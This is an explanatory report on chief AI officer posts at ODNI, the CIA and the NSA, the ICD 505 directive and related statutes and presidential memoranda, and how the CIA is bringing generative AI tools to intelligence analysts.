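# Chief AI officers of the US intelligence community

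## The AI posts at ODNI, the CIA and the NSA, and who has held them

The US intelligence community (IC) consists of 18 government agencies and offices. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) are independent. Nine others belong to the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA) and the intelligence arms of the military services. The remaining seven are in other departments. For example, the FBI's intelligence branch is part of the Department of Justice. US law calls each of the 18 an "element" and, since December 2025, has required each to have a chief AI officer, a senior official who oversees the element's work with artificial intelligence. Another official at ODNI, the IC chief AI officer, sets direction for all 18 elements.

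### Three agencies, three different jobs

The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) heads ODNI, leads the IC and is the president's principal adviser on intelligence. According to ODNI's *Leadership* page, the director also oversees the National Intelligence Program, the community's shared budget, and must ensure that every element obeys the Constitution and the law. ODNI works mainly through money, meetings and directives that bind the other agencies, and does not run spies or intercept messages itself. Its directive on AI, ICD 505, dates from January 2025.

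The CIA recruits human sources abroad, analyzes intelligence of every kind for the president and other policymakers, and conducts covert action. The NSA's two missions are signals intelligence and cybersecurity. Signals intelligence is information learned from foreign communications and other electronic signals. The cybersecurity mission mainly protects national security systems, which are the government computer systems used for intelligence, military or classified work. The NSA operates under the Defense Department and also reports to the DNI, according to DefenseScoop.

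ODNI's chief AI officer writes common rules and chairs a council of chief AI officers from the intelligence community's elements, but does not run the CIA's or the NSA's projects. The CIA's head of AI runs projects for that agency only. The chief of the NSA's AI Security Center has the narrower job of protecting AI systems from theft, sabotage and misuse.

That last job is separate from the post of NSA chief AI officer. The NSA is an element like any other, so its director must designate somebody to oversee the agency's own use of AI, whatever the security center does. US Cyber Command, the military command for operations in computer networks, also has a chief AI officer, whose post can be confused with the NSA's because the two organizations share a campus and a commander. Matishak (2026) reported in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* that the Cyber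 Command job went to Ronzelle Green, previously head of research and development at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, in September 2026. Green's appointment does not show who does the equivalent work at the NSA.

### Where the posts came from

The NSA center is older than the IC-wide post. General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced it at the National Press Club on 28 September 2023. According to the Associated Press' *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023), the decision followed an internal study that identified protecting AI models from theft and sabotage as a major national security challenge, a concern that grew with the arrival of generative AI. Nakasone said the center would draw on foreign intelligence and help develop guidelines, evaluation methods and risk frameworks for AI in national security systems and the defense industry.

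He placed it inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the part of the NSA that works with private companies and foreign partners. In a 2024 news item carried by the Air Force's 315th Airlift Wing, the Pentagon described the new center as combining AI security activities that the NSA had been running separately.

ODNI's post followed in April 2024, when John Beieler, the DNI's top science and technology adviser, confirmed at an industry event that he was now also chief AI officer. MeriTalk (2024), a trade publication on government technology, called him the first person to hold the title for the intelligence community. It also noted that one week earlier the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, had told federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers within 60 days.

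It is unclear whether that order bound the intelligence agencies. Vice President Kamala Harris told reporters that it went to "all Federal agencies", which, taken literally, would include the CIA and ODNI. But federal technology rules often exempt intelligence agencies or national security systems in whole or in part, and neither Harris's remark nor MeriTalk's report addresses exemptions. The order did not start the process, however. Beieler told his audience that a council of chief AI officers from all 18 elements had been meeting every two weeks for two months, according to Federal News Network, which covers the federal workforce. Those meetings therefore began around February, before the budget office issued its policy at the end of March.

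Congress provided the firmer legal basis for these posts. A law of December 2022 required the head of each intelligence community element to choose a senior official as "designated element lead" for AI. An amendment of 18 December 2025 replaced that phrase with "designated Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer". The wording and its history appear in PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*, a copy of the relevant section of the US Code.

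The amendment changed the lead's title to chief AI officer but kept the responsibility for "overseeing and coordinating" the element's AI efforts. Under the law, this includes bringing together the purchasing, technology, staffing and financial sides of adopting AI, and meeting regularly with the DNI. The title was already in use on Beieler's council more than a year and a half before Congress wrote it into law.

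However, the statute requires only the heads of the elements to appoint someone. The section assumes that an IC-wide chief AI officer exists and gives that officer duties, chiefly over the testing of AI models, but it doesn't require the DNI to create or fill the post. One of those duties, setting the testing standards, may also go to "any officer designated by the Director". A director would therefore have some room to shrink the IC-wide role, whereas an agency that left its own post empty would be breaking the law.

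### Beieler and Curran at ODNI

Beieler, who holds a doctorate in political science from Pennsylvania State University, came to the job from machine learning research. He worked as a data scientist at the firm Caerus Associates and as a research scientist at a Johns Hopkins center for language technology. In 2017 he joined the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the part of ODNI that funds high-risk research. According to ARLIS's *John Beieler, PhD*, his programs there dealt with human language technology, machine learning and the vulnerabilities of AI systems, so he had worked on AI security well before it was part of his title. ODNI selected him as its director of science and technology in June 2019, and he added the AI post in 2024. He now runs ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory that does research for the Defense Department and the IC.

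His successor is Allison Curran, who has a doctorate in analytical chemistry from Florida International University and did postdoctoral research in an FBI counterterrorism forensics unit. According to ODNI, she has since worked in technology policy and venture capital. She served at the White House under two administrations, as assistant director for intelligence programs in the Office of Science and Technology Policy and as the National Security Council's director for emerging technology threats. ODNI gives no date for her appointment, but its leadership page mentions another official who took office on 14 September 2026, so she held the post on that date or later.

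Curran is deputy DNI for policy and capabilities, director of science and technology, and IC chief AI officer, and she chairs both the science and technology committee and the council of chief AI officers. Beieler held the AI post alongside his science and technology duties, so neither has done it as a full-time job. As a deputy director, Curran outranks Beieler's old grade of assistant director, and because she already runs policy for the IC, she is well placed to get AI rules issued. But she also has to divide her time between AI and a larger portfolio than Beieler had. Which effect is stronger depends on how much of the work her staff can do, and that isn't shown on an organization chart.

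### The CIA and NSA posts

Lakshmi Raman, the CIA's director of artificial intelligence innovation, has been the agency's public face on AI. She joined in 2002 as a software developer, then led software projects and large data science and business analytics efforts. She also worked on sharing information between the CIA and its partners in the intelligence community. These details come from *Lakshmi Raman*, a speaker's biography from the Potomac Officers Club, which organizes events for government contractors. Raman has a master's degree in computer science from the University of Chicago.

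Raman is the last holder on record. Her biography calls her the current holder, but it is undated and the only year it mentions is 2002, so it can't establish who held the job in late 2026. The CIA also reorganized its technology offices in 2026 and may have dropped the title then.

Tahira Mammen, the NSA center's first known chief, took over as acting chief in December 2023, about three months after Nakasone's announcement, according to *Tahira Mammen*, a biography from the Intelligence and National Security Alliance, a professional association. She joined the NSA in 2005 through a development program for mathematicians who work on codes, then spent more than a decade in computer network operations. Before taking over the center, she was cybersecurity director at the agency's Texas site. She has degrees in Russian linguistics, mathematics and statistics.

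That biography, too, is undated, and the NSA's web page for the center does not list a chief. The last firm date for the position is therefore December 2023, when Mammen started, and newer evidence would be needed to say that she is still the chief in December 2026.

In 2024 Vinh Nguyen held another post at the NSA, chief responsible AI officer. Judging by its title, this post was closer than Mammen's to the element chief AI officer that the law now requires, because it concerned the agency's own use of AI. It is unclear from the title alone whether it became the statutory post or whether Nguyen stayed in it.

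### "Super Intelligence"

The AI Security Center is now hard to find under its original name. In September 2026 President Trump began to call AI "Super Intelligence", or SI. As Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'*, this was already a term of art among researchers, who use "superintelligence" for hypothetical or future systems that far exceed human ability. The administration uses it for all AI, including ordinary software. The law firm Arnold & Porter noted in November 2026 that an executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to adopt the term but did not change the legal definition of AI. The statutory title therefore remains chief *artificial intelligence* officer.

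The NSA's AI Security Center became the Super Intelligence Security Center. A press release from the NSA (2026) used the new name on 20 October, for guidance the center issued jointly with other agencies. The center's stated mission has hardly changed. Nakasone spoke in 2023 of promoting the secure development and adoption of AI within national security systems and the defense industry, and the mission statement on the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page expresses the same idea with "SI" in place of "AI". The center is still part of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, according to that page.

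The substitution produces some odd sentences, such as the NSA's claim to "decades-long SI expertise", which makes sense only if SI means machine learning rather than machines smarter than people. A reader who doesn't know about the order could easily conclude that the NSA is hiding such machines.

Renaming an office can also make it harder to follow. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office was likewise renamed the SIO, and its website was redesigned. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts then urged the Pentagon to publish more about the office, as it used to do. Documents about the NSA center from before and after September 2026 need separate searches, although they concern one organization.

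### The officials above them

Curran answers to Jay Clayton, who became the ninth DNI on 3 August 2026. Clayton, a corporate lawyer, chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, from 2017 to 2020. He was the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan before taking over at ODNI. He is at least the third director since the IC-wide post began. Beieler's council reported to Avril Haines under President Biden, and Tulsi Gabbard led ODNI earlier in Trump's second term.

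In early October 2026 Trump gave Clayton a second role, as head of a new White House "Super Intelligence Force". The group is to coordinate the government's engagement with AI, according to *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Duster, 2026). This was unfamiliar work for a spy chief. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described it as broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. Two weeks later the task force was concentrating on how to use existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly, according to *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026).

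When Congress gave the IC chief AI officer duties over model testing in December 2025, it specified that those provisions do not apply to any part of government outside the IC. Curran's testing standards therefore apply only within the IC, while Clayton's task force deals with the companies that build the models. Clayton may carry lessons from one role to the other, but his White House job does not extend Curran's authority.

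CIA Director John Ratcliffe, who was DNI during Trump's first term, has repeatedly and publicly called for faster adoption of AI. He reorganized the agency's technology offices as part of that effort.

The NSA's reporting chain is longer and less settled. General Joshua Rudd, a career Special Forces officer, won confirmation in March 2026 as head of both the NSA and Cyber Command, with Tim Kosiba as his deputy at the NSA. By June the agency had also filled its main cybersecurity jobs, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSA taps three officials for top cybersecurity positions* (2026). David Imbordino became head of the Cybersecurity Directorate, with Holly Baroody as his deputy. Bruce Jones became head of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which put him directly above the AI Security Center. The Record reported that Imbordino had been the directorate's acting head and that it had lacked a permanent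 one for about a year.

About three months into that arrangement, Rudd told his staff that he would replace the existing directorates with five "mission centers", including one for AI and one for cybersecurity. According to sources in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026), Rudd had chosen the head of the AI center by mid-September, but the NSA had not announced a name. The sources could not say what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, and with it the AI Security Center's place in the agency. The October press release shows that the AI Security Center was still operating under its new name five weeks later, but not whether it will be placed under the AI chief or the cybersecurity chief.

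Nakasone, who now sits on OpenAI's board, called the overhaul "probably necessary" in October (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is 'probably needed'*). He added that the result would depend on how the NSA carried it out. The agency's record gives some grounds for that caution. Matishak found that current and former officials still regard the last reorganization on this scale, about a decade ago, as a failure that left the NSA more confused. The five mission centers are due to be fully operational in January 2027.

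## Setting common AI rules for 18 agencies

The IC's common AI rules have accumulated since 2020, and in June 2026 President Trump rescinded a memorandum on which some of them depend.

### The 2020 principles and the 2024 guidance

In 2020 the IC adopted ethics principles for AI, which John Ratcliffe, then the DNI, approved, according to ODNI's press release *Intelligence Community Releases Artificial Intelligence Principles and Framework* (23 July 2020). Digital Watch's *US Intelligence Community releases AI principles* lists six commitments: to respect the law and act with integrity, to be transparent and accountable, to be objective and equitable, to keep AI human-centered, to make it secure and resilient, and to draw on science and technology. The full text of the principles calls for human judgment especially where an action could deprive people of constitutional rights. The principles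 are aims and don't include a test for whether a system meets them. They matter mainly because ICD 505 and a federal statute now require AI policies to follow them.

A later document dealt with whether buying an AI model counts as collecting the personal information in its training data. Executive Order 12333, from 1981, governs how intelligence agencies collect, keep and share information about "US persons", a category that includes citizens, permanent residents and most US companies. Each agency applies the order through its own guidelines, which the Attorney General approves. Companies train foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, on huge amounts of text that includes personal information about Americans, so an agency that buys such a model might have "collected" all of that information.

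In interim guidance that the Intelligence Community (2024) adopted in the fall of 2024, government lawyers concluded that buying an AI model does not generally count as collecting its training data. It may count if the agency can access the data in its original form and has the authority and intention to do so. If a chatbot gives an analyst information that the agency doesn't already hold, and the analyst copies, saves or uses it, the lawyers presume that the agency has collected it.

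An agency may also fine-tune a model, or train it further, on intelligence it has gathered itself. The Attorney General's guidelines then apply, including, "where applicable", their rules on searching, keeping and sharing information. Feldman (2026), in *The Collection Fallacy*, argues that these rules make no sense for a model. The Defense Department's guidelines, for example, generally allow an agency to keep unevaluated information about US persons for no more than five years. Deleting an expired document from a database doesn't remove its influence from a model trained on it, and nobody can reliably do that without retraining. One expired document could therefore force the agency to retrain or discard the whole model. Feldman expects cautious agency lawyers to avoid fine-tuning and to buy commercial models that the agencies can't inspect. He proposes an exemption for models shown not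 to reproduce personal information.

The mismatch is real, but Feldman probably overstates its effect. The words "where applicable" give agency lawyers some discretion, although he doubts they will use it. He names no agency that dropped a model because of the mismatch. Defense Llama, his example of a fine-tuned model, runs on classified networks and was trained on military doctrine, humanitarian law and intelligence guides. The restriction covers information that falls under the guidelines, so it doesn't affect other training material.

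The lawyers promised to review the guidance every six months. No revision had become public when Feldman's article appeared in July 2026, though a review does not always lead to a revision.

### One model's path through ICD 505

By then ODNI had also written a broader directive. The Washington Times (2024) reported in May 2024 that the coming rules would set minimum standards for all 18 agencies. In August John Beieler, then the IC chief AI officer, told the newspaper that the work focused on issues such as ethical use and monitoring models after deployment. He wanted rules that would last regardless of who was in charge.

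DNI Avril Haines signed ICD 505 on 17 January 2025, three days before Trump took office. ODNI later made technical amendments to reflect his orders against diversity programs, but the amended directive, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), still requires agencies to look for unintended bias. The directive makes the IC chief AI officer accountable for carrying it out and leaves most of the daily work to the agencies.

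An agency that wants a commercial language model to summarize its field reports must first decide, through a set process, whether the model suits that use. It would have to decide separately whether the same model may rank people for investigation. If the agency trains the model further, it may use only synthetic data or data that it obtained and uses lawfully.

The agency then documents the model in a registry that staff across the IC can search, with separate registries for the most sensitive entries. This duty starts only when the IC chief AI officer designates a registry, and it is unclear whether that has happened. The agency must also judge the system's likely benefits and risks in an impact assessment. The directive ties its content to the Biden-era memorandum that Trump has since rescinded.

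Once analysts use the model, the agency must keep testing it for unexpected changes in performance, continuously or at intervals it chooses. Staff need approval from the agency's chief AI officer before they attack the model as a test. Analysts must be able to reject what the model produces, and they remain responsible for their conclusions. People who receive summaries that AI produced or substantially influenced should be told so, for example through a watermark. There are exceptions for operational and security reasons.

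The agency audits the model periodically, and its own personnel must be able to check the results. It also needs a procedure for reporting misuse to its chief AI officer and oversight offices, and to the IC chief AI officer where appropriate. The procedure should allow anonymous complaints "when appropriate".

When the agency wants to retire the model, another agency may depend on its summaries. If switching the model off could significantly harm that agency's necessary operations, the first agency must notify the IC chief AI officer at least 30 days ahead. The same deadline applies to any other planned change that could cause such harm. If the change is unexpected, the agency must give notice as soon as practicable. The IC chief AI officer can pass the warning to the council and help the two agencies find a solution, but the directive includes no power to stop the change.

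### Exemptions and waivers

Free public AI tools are exempt from most of these requirements if the agency gets them on the same terms as the public, has not modified them and uses them lawfully. For example, an analyst could try a free chatbot without registering it. But the directive's risk-management rules still apply, including any restrictions on what staff may use AI for.

Trials before a purchase are also exempt if the agency does not otherwise use the product in its operations. Without this exemption, an agency would have to register and audit every product it wanted to compare. Another exemption covers tools that a parent department supplies outside the IC's networks for non-intelligence purposes, which might include a Treasury-wide chatbot for personnel questions.

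The waivers matter more because they apply to systems the directive does cover. ICD 505 instructs the IC chief AI officer to set minimum risk-management practices for the whole IC, but each agency may waive those practices for itself. The agency must report a waiver to the IC chief AI officer within three days of granting it, and that officer makes it available to ODNI's Civil Liberties and Privacy Officer. Neither official has a stated power to overturn the waiver.

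The waiver clause covers minimum practices but not prohibited uses. According to Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, the Department of Homeland Security's own AI policy lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the bans on particular uses, and experts have objected. That policy is separate from ICD 505, but the department contains two IC elements, which may have to follow both.

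Under ICD 505, each agency approves its own models, chooses how often to test them, audits them and can exempt itself from some safeguards. This is understandable in secret work, where few outsiders have the clearance to check anything, but it makes the system depend heavily on how independent each agency's chief AI officer and privacy staff are.

### How the classification rule works

A model trained on classified reports can sometimes repeat them. Feldman notes that models have reproduced passages from their training data, especially passages that occur often or contain unusual patterns. ICD 505 therefore requires each agency's chief AI officer to decide whether a model has "reasonable potential" to reveal or recreate classified data it has been exposed to.

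If it does, its output takes the highest classification level of everything the model has processed, along with the most restrictive control markings, which further limit sharing. Suppose an agency trains a model on 50,000 Secret reports and 20 Top Secret ones that foreigners may not see. An analyst asks it to summarize three newspaper articles about a port strike. A summary written by hand would be unclassified, but the model's is Top Secret by default and closed to foreigners because of 20 reports that have nothing to do with the strike. A colleague with only a Secret clearance can't read it, and the analyst can't send it to an allied service.

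Staff may apply a different marking if established classification guidance warrants one. For example, if the agency's guide treats summaries of press articles as unclassified, the analyst can mark this one unclassified. If the guide has no such entry, the high marking will probably stay. If the chief AI officer decides that the model can't reasonably reveal the data it was exposed to, its summaries get the same marking as comparable human work.

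Chief AI officers probably lean toward caution in that decision, because they may be responsible for a leak if they wrongly clear a model. If they are too strict, the harm falls on analysts, who can't share their work.

An agency could reduce the problem by training separate models for each classification level. It could also leave the model unchanged and have it look up documents when needed, which the interim guidance calls augmentation. The reports then stay in a database rather than in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. Feldman considers augmentation legally safer than fine-tuning, but warns that it can be slower and may work less well. Augmentation doesn't automatically settle how the model should be marked, because ICD 505 does not define "exposed" and a model can still reveal a document it has just looked up. If two agencies judge the same model differently,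 the IC chief AI officer is supposed to help reconcile their judgments.

### What Congress requires

ICD 505 was also ODNI's response to a legal deadline. Under 50 U.S.C. 3334m, the section of the US Code on AI in the IC, the DNI had to establish AI policies by 22 December 2024 and review them every year. According to PolicyRisk's copy of the statute, the policies had to include a common vocabulary and minimum guidelines for evaluating models. Those guidelines had to cover when to retrain or retire a model, how to enforce performance goals in contracts and when to test for weaknesses an attacker could use. The statute also required minimum documentation of purchased tools and of synthetic training data.

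Haines signed the directive, ICD 505, 26 days late, and it left part of the work for later. It defines AI but offers no wider vocabulary, lets agencies decide how often to test, and tells the IC's chief data officer to write the standards for documenting training data. Unless ODNI filled these gaps in unpublished documents, it missed the deadline for the full work by more than 26 days.

The December 2025 amendments added more duties. The new testing standards for models must be proportionate to risk, so a tool that drafts meeting notes should presumably face lighter tests than one that identifies objects in satellite images. The standards must cover safety, fairness and lawfulness as well as performance, but Congress set no deadline for them. The IC chief AI officer must also set standards for secure computing environments in which agencies can test models before buying them.

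Another amendment concerns ICD 505's exemption for free tools. Some powerful models are free to download, and an agency that runs an unmodified copy on a classified network could argue that the exemption applies. Congress has told the DNI to apply the IC's AI policies to public models in classified environments "to the greatest extent possible", but the public text of ICD 505 still contains the original exemption.

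Congress also wants agencies to avoid building duplicate AI systems. The IC's chief information officer, working with the IC chief AI officer, has until 18 December 2026, two weeks from now, to identify the AI systems that other agencies could most easily reuse. For those systems, each agency's chief AI officer must adopt a policy that promotes sharing code, models and weights where practical. But the 2024 guidance does not authorize an agency to share a model trained on intelligence the agency collected. Other agencies may want these models most, but each one needs a separate legal review.

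In a provision on political bias, Congress specified that the new rules on testing and public models give no intelligence official authority to make a vendor alter a model "to favor a particular viewpoint". Officials therefore cannot use those rules as a pretext for such pressure, but the provision does not generally ban it under other authorities.

The law also required standards for removing the Chinese company DeepSeek's application, and any successor, from the IC's national security systems. The standards must cover contractors' systems, with exceptions for research and national security purposes. The law refers to an application or service, so it is less clear whether it covers a DeepSeek model that an agency downloads and runs itself. ODNI had to develop the first standards by 16 February 2026. It is unclear whether it did, and the law does not require it to publish them.

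### The memorandum behind ICD 505

Parts of ICD 505 are based on National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden issued on 24 October 2024 with a companion framework. The framework prohibited some uses of AI, identified high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum risk-management practices.

On 5 June 2026, Trump replaced the memorandum and rescinded its "associated guidance" through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). In a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House said the old memorandum had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and fostered dependence on single vendors.

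NSPM-11 does not define "associated guidance". The term almost certainly covers the companion framework. It might also cover the interim guidance on foundation models, since that guidance ties its six-month reviews to Biden's memorandum. Even if it does, agencies would still have to obey the rules that the interim guidance interprets, because Executive Order 12333 and the Attorney General's guidelines remain in force.

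The Intelligence Community's website still lists both documents, with "SI" instead of "AI" in their titles. The administration adopted that term in September 2026, months after the rescission, so someone seems to have edited the page since then and left the documents there. The edit could have been a simple search-and-replace, which makes it weak evidence that either document still applies.

There is a stronger case that ICD 505 itself remains in force. Its legal authority comes from statutes and Executive Order 12333, and ODNI includes it in an undated list of directives. The registry, audits, misuse reports and classification rule do not depend on Biden's memorandum, but the impact assessments and minimum risk-management practices do. A lawyer could argue that ICD 505 adopted the memorandum's requirements in January 2025 and that they apply until the DNI removes them. Another could argue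 that a reference to a rescinded document has no effect. Under the second reading, an agency may no longer have any minimum practices to waive, unless the IC chief AI officer has written separate ones.

NSPM-11 was supposed to fill the gap. It gave the White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, until 3 September 2026 (90 days) to issue a new policy on governing AI in national security systems. The agencies would then update their own rules and review them every year. There is no sign of a public version of the policy. By 3 October the DNI also had to revise purchasing processes so that agencies can get the newest models from several vendors and, with the NSA, submit standard testing methods. ODNI therefore has separate orders from Congress and the president to write testing rules.

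ODNI was already working on a new AI framework before NSPM-11. In March 2026, its *DNI Gabbard Announces Largest-Ever Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Investment and Modernization Effort* (2026) mentioned a policy framework, governance and standards "to accelerate AI adoption" for cybersecurity and other critical technology. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (2026) described the framework as part of a wider push to modernize the IC's technology. Neither account explains whether the framework would replace ICD 505 or add to it, and Tulsi Gabbard, the director who announced it, has since left.

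Allison Curran, the current IC chief AI officer, does not appear to have spoken publicly about AI rules. The best clue to her directorate's priorities is an undated ODNI job notice, which describes a "Mission AI Campaign" to build capabilities across several agencies. Such campaigns run for 18 to 36 months. The emphasis on adoption is not entirely new, since ICD 505 also presents good governance as a way to "accelerate and increase" the use of AI.

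Civil-liberties critics have focused on NSPM-11 rather than on ICD 505's waivers. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC objects that the order calls for respect for rights but gives agencies little information on how to ensure it. EPIC points out that NSPM-11 has no equivalent to the old framework's concrete prohibitions and minimum practices. It also worries that the order refers to the privacy of "American citizens", when the law protects many noncitizens too. That wording alone does not remove anyone's protection, because Executive Order 12333 still covers permanent residents.

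The administration gives its answer in the order, where it blames earlier governments for "undue bureaucracy", forbids unlawful surveillance, and holds commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties. EPIC has the stronger case on this point, because those officials were already responsible for obeying the law, and the framework was meant to tell them what to check before a system went into use. ICD 505 does require some outside scrutiny of the agencies. ODNI's Civil Liberties and Privacy Officer must report on AI oversight at least once a year, but the report goes to the DNI, and the directive does not require ODNI to publish it.

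## Bringing generative AI to intelligence analysts

While ODNI worked on common rules, the CIA was already giving analysts generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The agency first used it with public information and later with secret material.

### From public information to top secret systems

Before 2022, the CIA used AI mainly to sort, translate and transcribe. A program might pick out the reports that mentioned a certain missile, or turn a recorded speech into text, and an analyst would then read the result. The agency's AI office opened under Lakshmi Raman in January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT was released.

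Osiris, a chatbot for open-source intelligence (information from public or commercial sources, such as foreign news), was the first generative tool to spread widely. By 2024, thousands of analysts across the IC were using it. Open sources were a sensible place to start because there is far too much material for people to read and the text contains no secrets.

By April 2025 the CIA had generative tools on its top secret systems too. Raman told a summit at Vanderbilt University that the tools helped analysts summarize, search and come up with objections to their own arguments, according to The Washington Times (2025). Her office had also built a central platform for running AI models and a searchable collection of tools and datasets, according to Vanderbilt University's *AI is a strategic necessity in modern intelligence work, national security*.

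In April 2026 Deputy Director Michael Ellis announced that every platform CIA analysts work on would have a built-in AI assistant within a couple of years.

### Raman's view of AI

In March 2024, Raman set out a three-part strategy in *Spies Supercharged* (2024), an episode of the CIA's podcast *The Langley Files*. The CIA would study how adversaries use AI, use AI in its own work, and govern and evaluate its tools. A host asked whether AI might someday help an analyst spot a terrorist threat that a human alone would miss. Raman replied that the gains would come from people and machines working together.

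Juliane Gallina, then head of the CIA's Directorate of Digital Innovation and Raman's superior, supported this with an example from chess. She said a human and an AI playing together beat either one playing alone. This was true for some years after computers overtook the best players, but chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little. Better reasons for keeping analysts involved include their knowledge of sources and their responsibility for the result.

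At Vanderbilt in April 2025, Raman went further. She imagined assistants that would help analysts get through reporting from thousands of sources, and expected AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, to be heavily involved in espionage. She still spoke of human control, saying the CIA understood "when it's important to have a human in the loop", but that is looser than a promise to have a person check everything.

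Raman added a fourth part to the CIA's AI strategy at a workshop covered in GovCIO Media & Research's *CIA Adds Fourth Pillar to AI Strategy, CAIO Says*. The article is undated, but the workshop probably took place after April 2025, when she was still describing three parts. The new part covers the agency's core missions: analysis, intelligence collection, covert action and counterintelligence. She wanted AI to be always available inside the programs officers use every day.

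By April 2025 her office had helped set up an internal AI Learning Center, and at the later workshop she said that everyone from general staff to senior leaders needed to understand the technology. She also argued that without a chief AI officer, an agency's adoption of AI could become fragmented, wasteful and less compliant with the rules.

Raman described AI throughout as an aid to officers, not a replacement for them. But the work it was meant to aid changed, and by the end it included the CIA's most sensitive activities.

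### One summary, step by step

Suppose a policymaker asks an analyst to assess by morning whether a foreign government is about to close a border crossing. Overnight, 600 relevant reports have arrived in Russian, Persian and Turkish. Some are news articles, some are intercepted messages and a few come from human sources.

The tool first ranks the reports by relevance, and the analyst reads the top 60. This can leave out important reports. For example, if the best report uses a local nickname for the crossing, the tool may rank it 400th, and nothing in the summary will show that it is missing. The analyst should read a sample of the rejected reports and search again with different terms.

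If a Persian-speaking source says he heard that trucks *might* turn back, an AI translation may say that they turned back. The tool may also spell one general's name in two ways, so that he appears to be two people. An analyst who doesn't read Persian can't catch either mistake, so a linguist needs to check the passages on which the answer depends.

The tool then uses a language model to write the summary. The model produces text that is likely given its training data and the documents supplied to it, but likely text can be false. If reports of this kind usually name a commander, the model may add a name that isn't in the documents. The summary can also obscure where information came from. If twelve news sites copied one agency's story, the summary may refer to "multiple reports" even though they all rely on a single source.

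Gallina said in 2024 that CIA analysts always show the material behind their conclusions, and that it is hard to trace newly generated text back to its sources. Tools that attach a citation to each sentence help, but a citation can point to a real report that doesn't support the sentence, so the analyst has to check the report.

The tool may also draft a conclusion, such as "closure is likely". In IC analysis, "likely" is defined as a probability of 55 to 80 percent. A model may produce the word only because similar reports use it, in which case the reader is given a probability that nobody has estimated. The analyst must estimate the probability from the evidence and judge separately how good that evidence is.

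By now the draft reads well, and the last 20 summaries were fine. People tend to trust a machine's confident output, a habit called automation bias. Speakers raised it as a significant concern at an April 2026 conference held by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that works on technology and national security, according to SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*. ICD 505 sets rules on responsibility and labeling, but they don't give the analyst more time to check the draft. Checking all 600 reports would cancel the tool's benefit, so it matters which claims the analyst checks.

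By 2025, Raman's analysts could ask the tool for arguments against its own draft, which may expose weak points. A model from a different company would probably critique the draft better, since it is less likely to miss the same problems.

### The argument in the CIA's own journal

*Studies in Intelligence*, which the CIA publishes, has carried both sides of this debate. Its authors speak for themselves and not for the agency.

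A skeptic writing there in March 2024 accepted that AI could take over routine summaries if people checked them. He objected to using it for harder questions because intelligence deals with incomplete and contradictory information, some of it from adversaries trying to deceive. He also cited an experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI tool became careless and relied on it instead of their own judgment.

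Models have improved enormously since then, which weakens his complaint that they were brittle and untested. The point about deception holds up better, because training works best where someone can check the answers, as in mathematics or programming. Nobody can look up what a foreign leader privately intends, and the leader may be planting false clues.

An article in the June 2026 issue focused more on the risks to analysts. AI now helps frame questions before analysts reach a conclusion, so it can steer their reasoning without making an obvious error. It can push them toward the mainstream interpretation, and junior staff may learn less if they take their drafts to a chatbot instead of a mentor. The article recommended using several models, keeping formal methods of dissent, and recording what the AI contributed and which prompts produced it.

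Supporters of faster change have answered in the same journal. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025) proposed that humans and machines collect, analyze and distribute intelligence at the same time instead of in sequence. *Software-Defined Intelligence* (September 2026), by Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warned that without change the IC could become obsolete before it noticed. Skeptics tend to overlook his point that an analyst who reads 60 of 600 reports without AI also misses what is in the other 540.

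The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, carried a more direct reply to the concern about lost sourcing. Finished reports have never included most of the analyst's reasoning, such as the explanations considered and rejected. AI tools could record each step in a searchable log, which would make the work easier to audit than it is today. This is a good answer to part of the problem, because a log can reliably show which documents a tool opened and what the analyst changed. However, a model's explanation of its conclusion may not match the process that produced the text.

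In *Emergent Intelligence or Emergent Advocacy?*, Russo (2026) objected to the 2025 essay's proposal to use intelligence to shape adversaries' behavior as well as explain it, because this could blur the line between analysis and advocacy. A system that acts on its own assessments is also less likely to check them.

In *AI and expertise* (September 2026), Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as delegation. Policymakers can't watch a foreign army themselves, so they entrust the watching and interpretation to an intelligence service. On this view, an analyst who leaves interpretation to a model is delegating it a second time, and the policymaker ought to know.

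### The first AI-generated report

Ellis gave the fullest public account of the CIA's plans on 9 April 2026, at the SCSP conference. He said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025. According to a Politico story that Simple News Channel (2026) reposted, the CIA "tested" these projects, which included translation and processing large datasets. The number is therefore weak evidence of how many tools analysts use.

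He also said that the CIA had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Accounts of this differ on how far people were involved:

| Account | How it describes the report |
|---|---|
| SCSP, the host | "AI-assisted" |
| Government Executive | AI "used to generate" it |
| Politico | "autonomous" |
| Semafor | written "without human involvement" |

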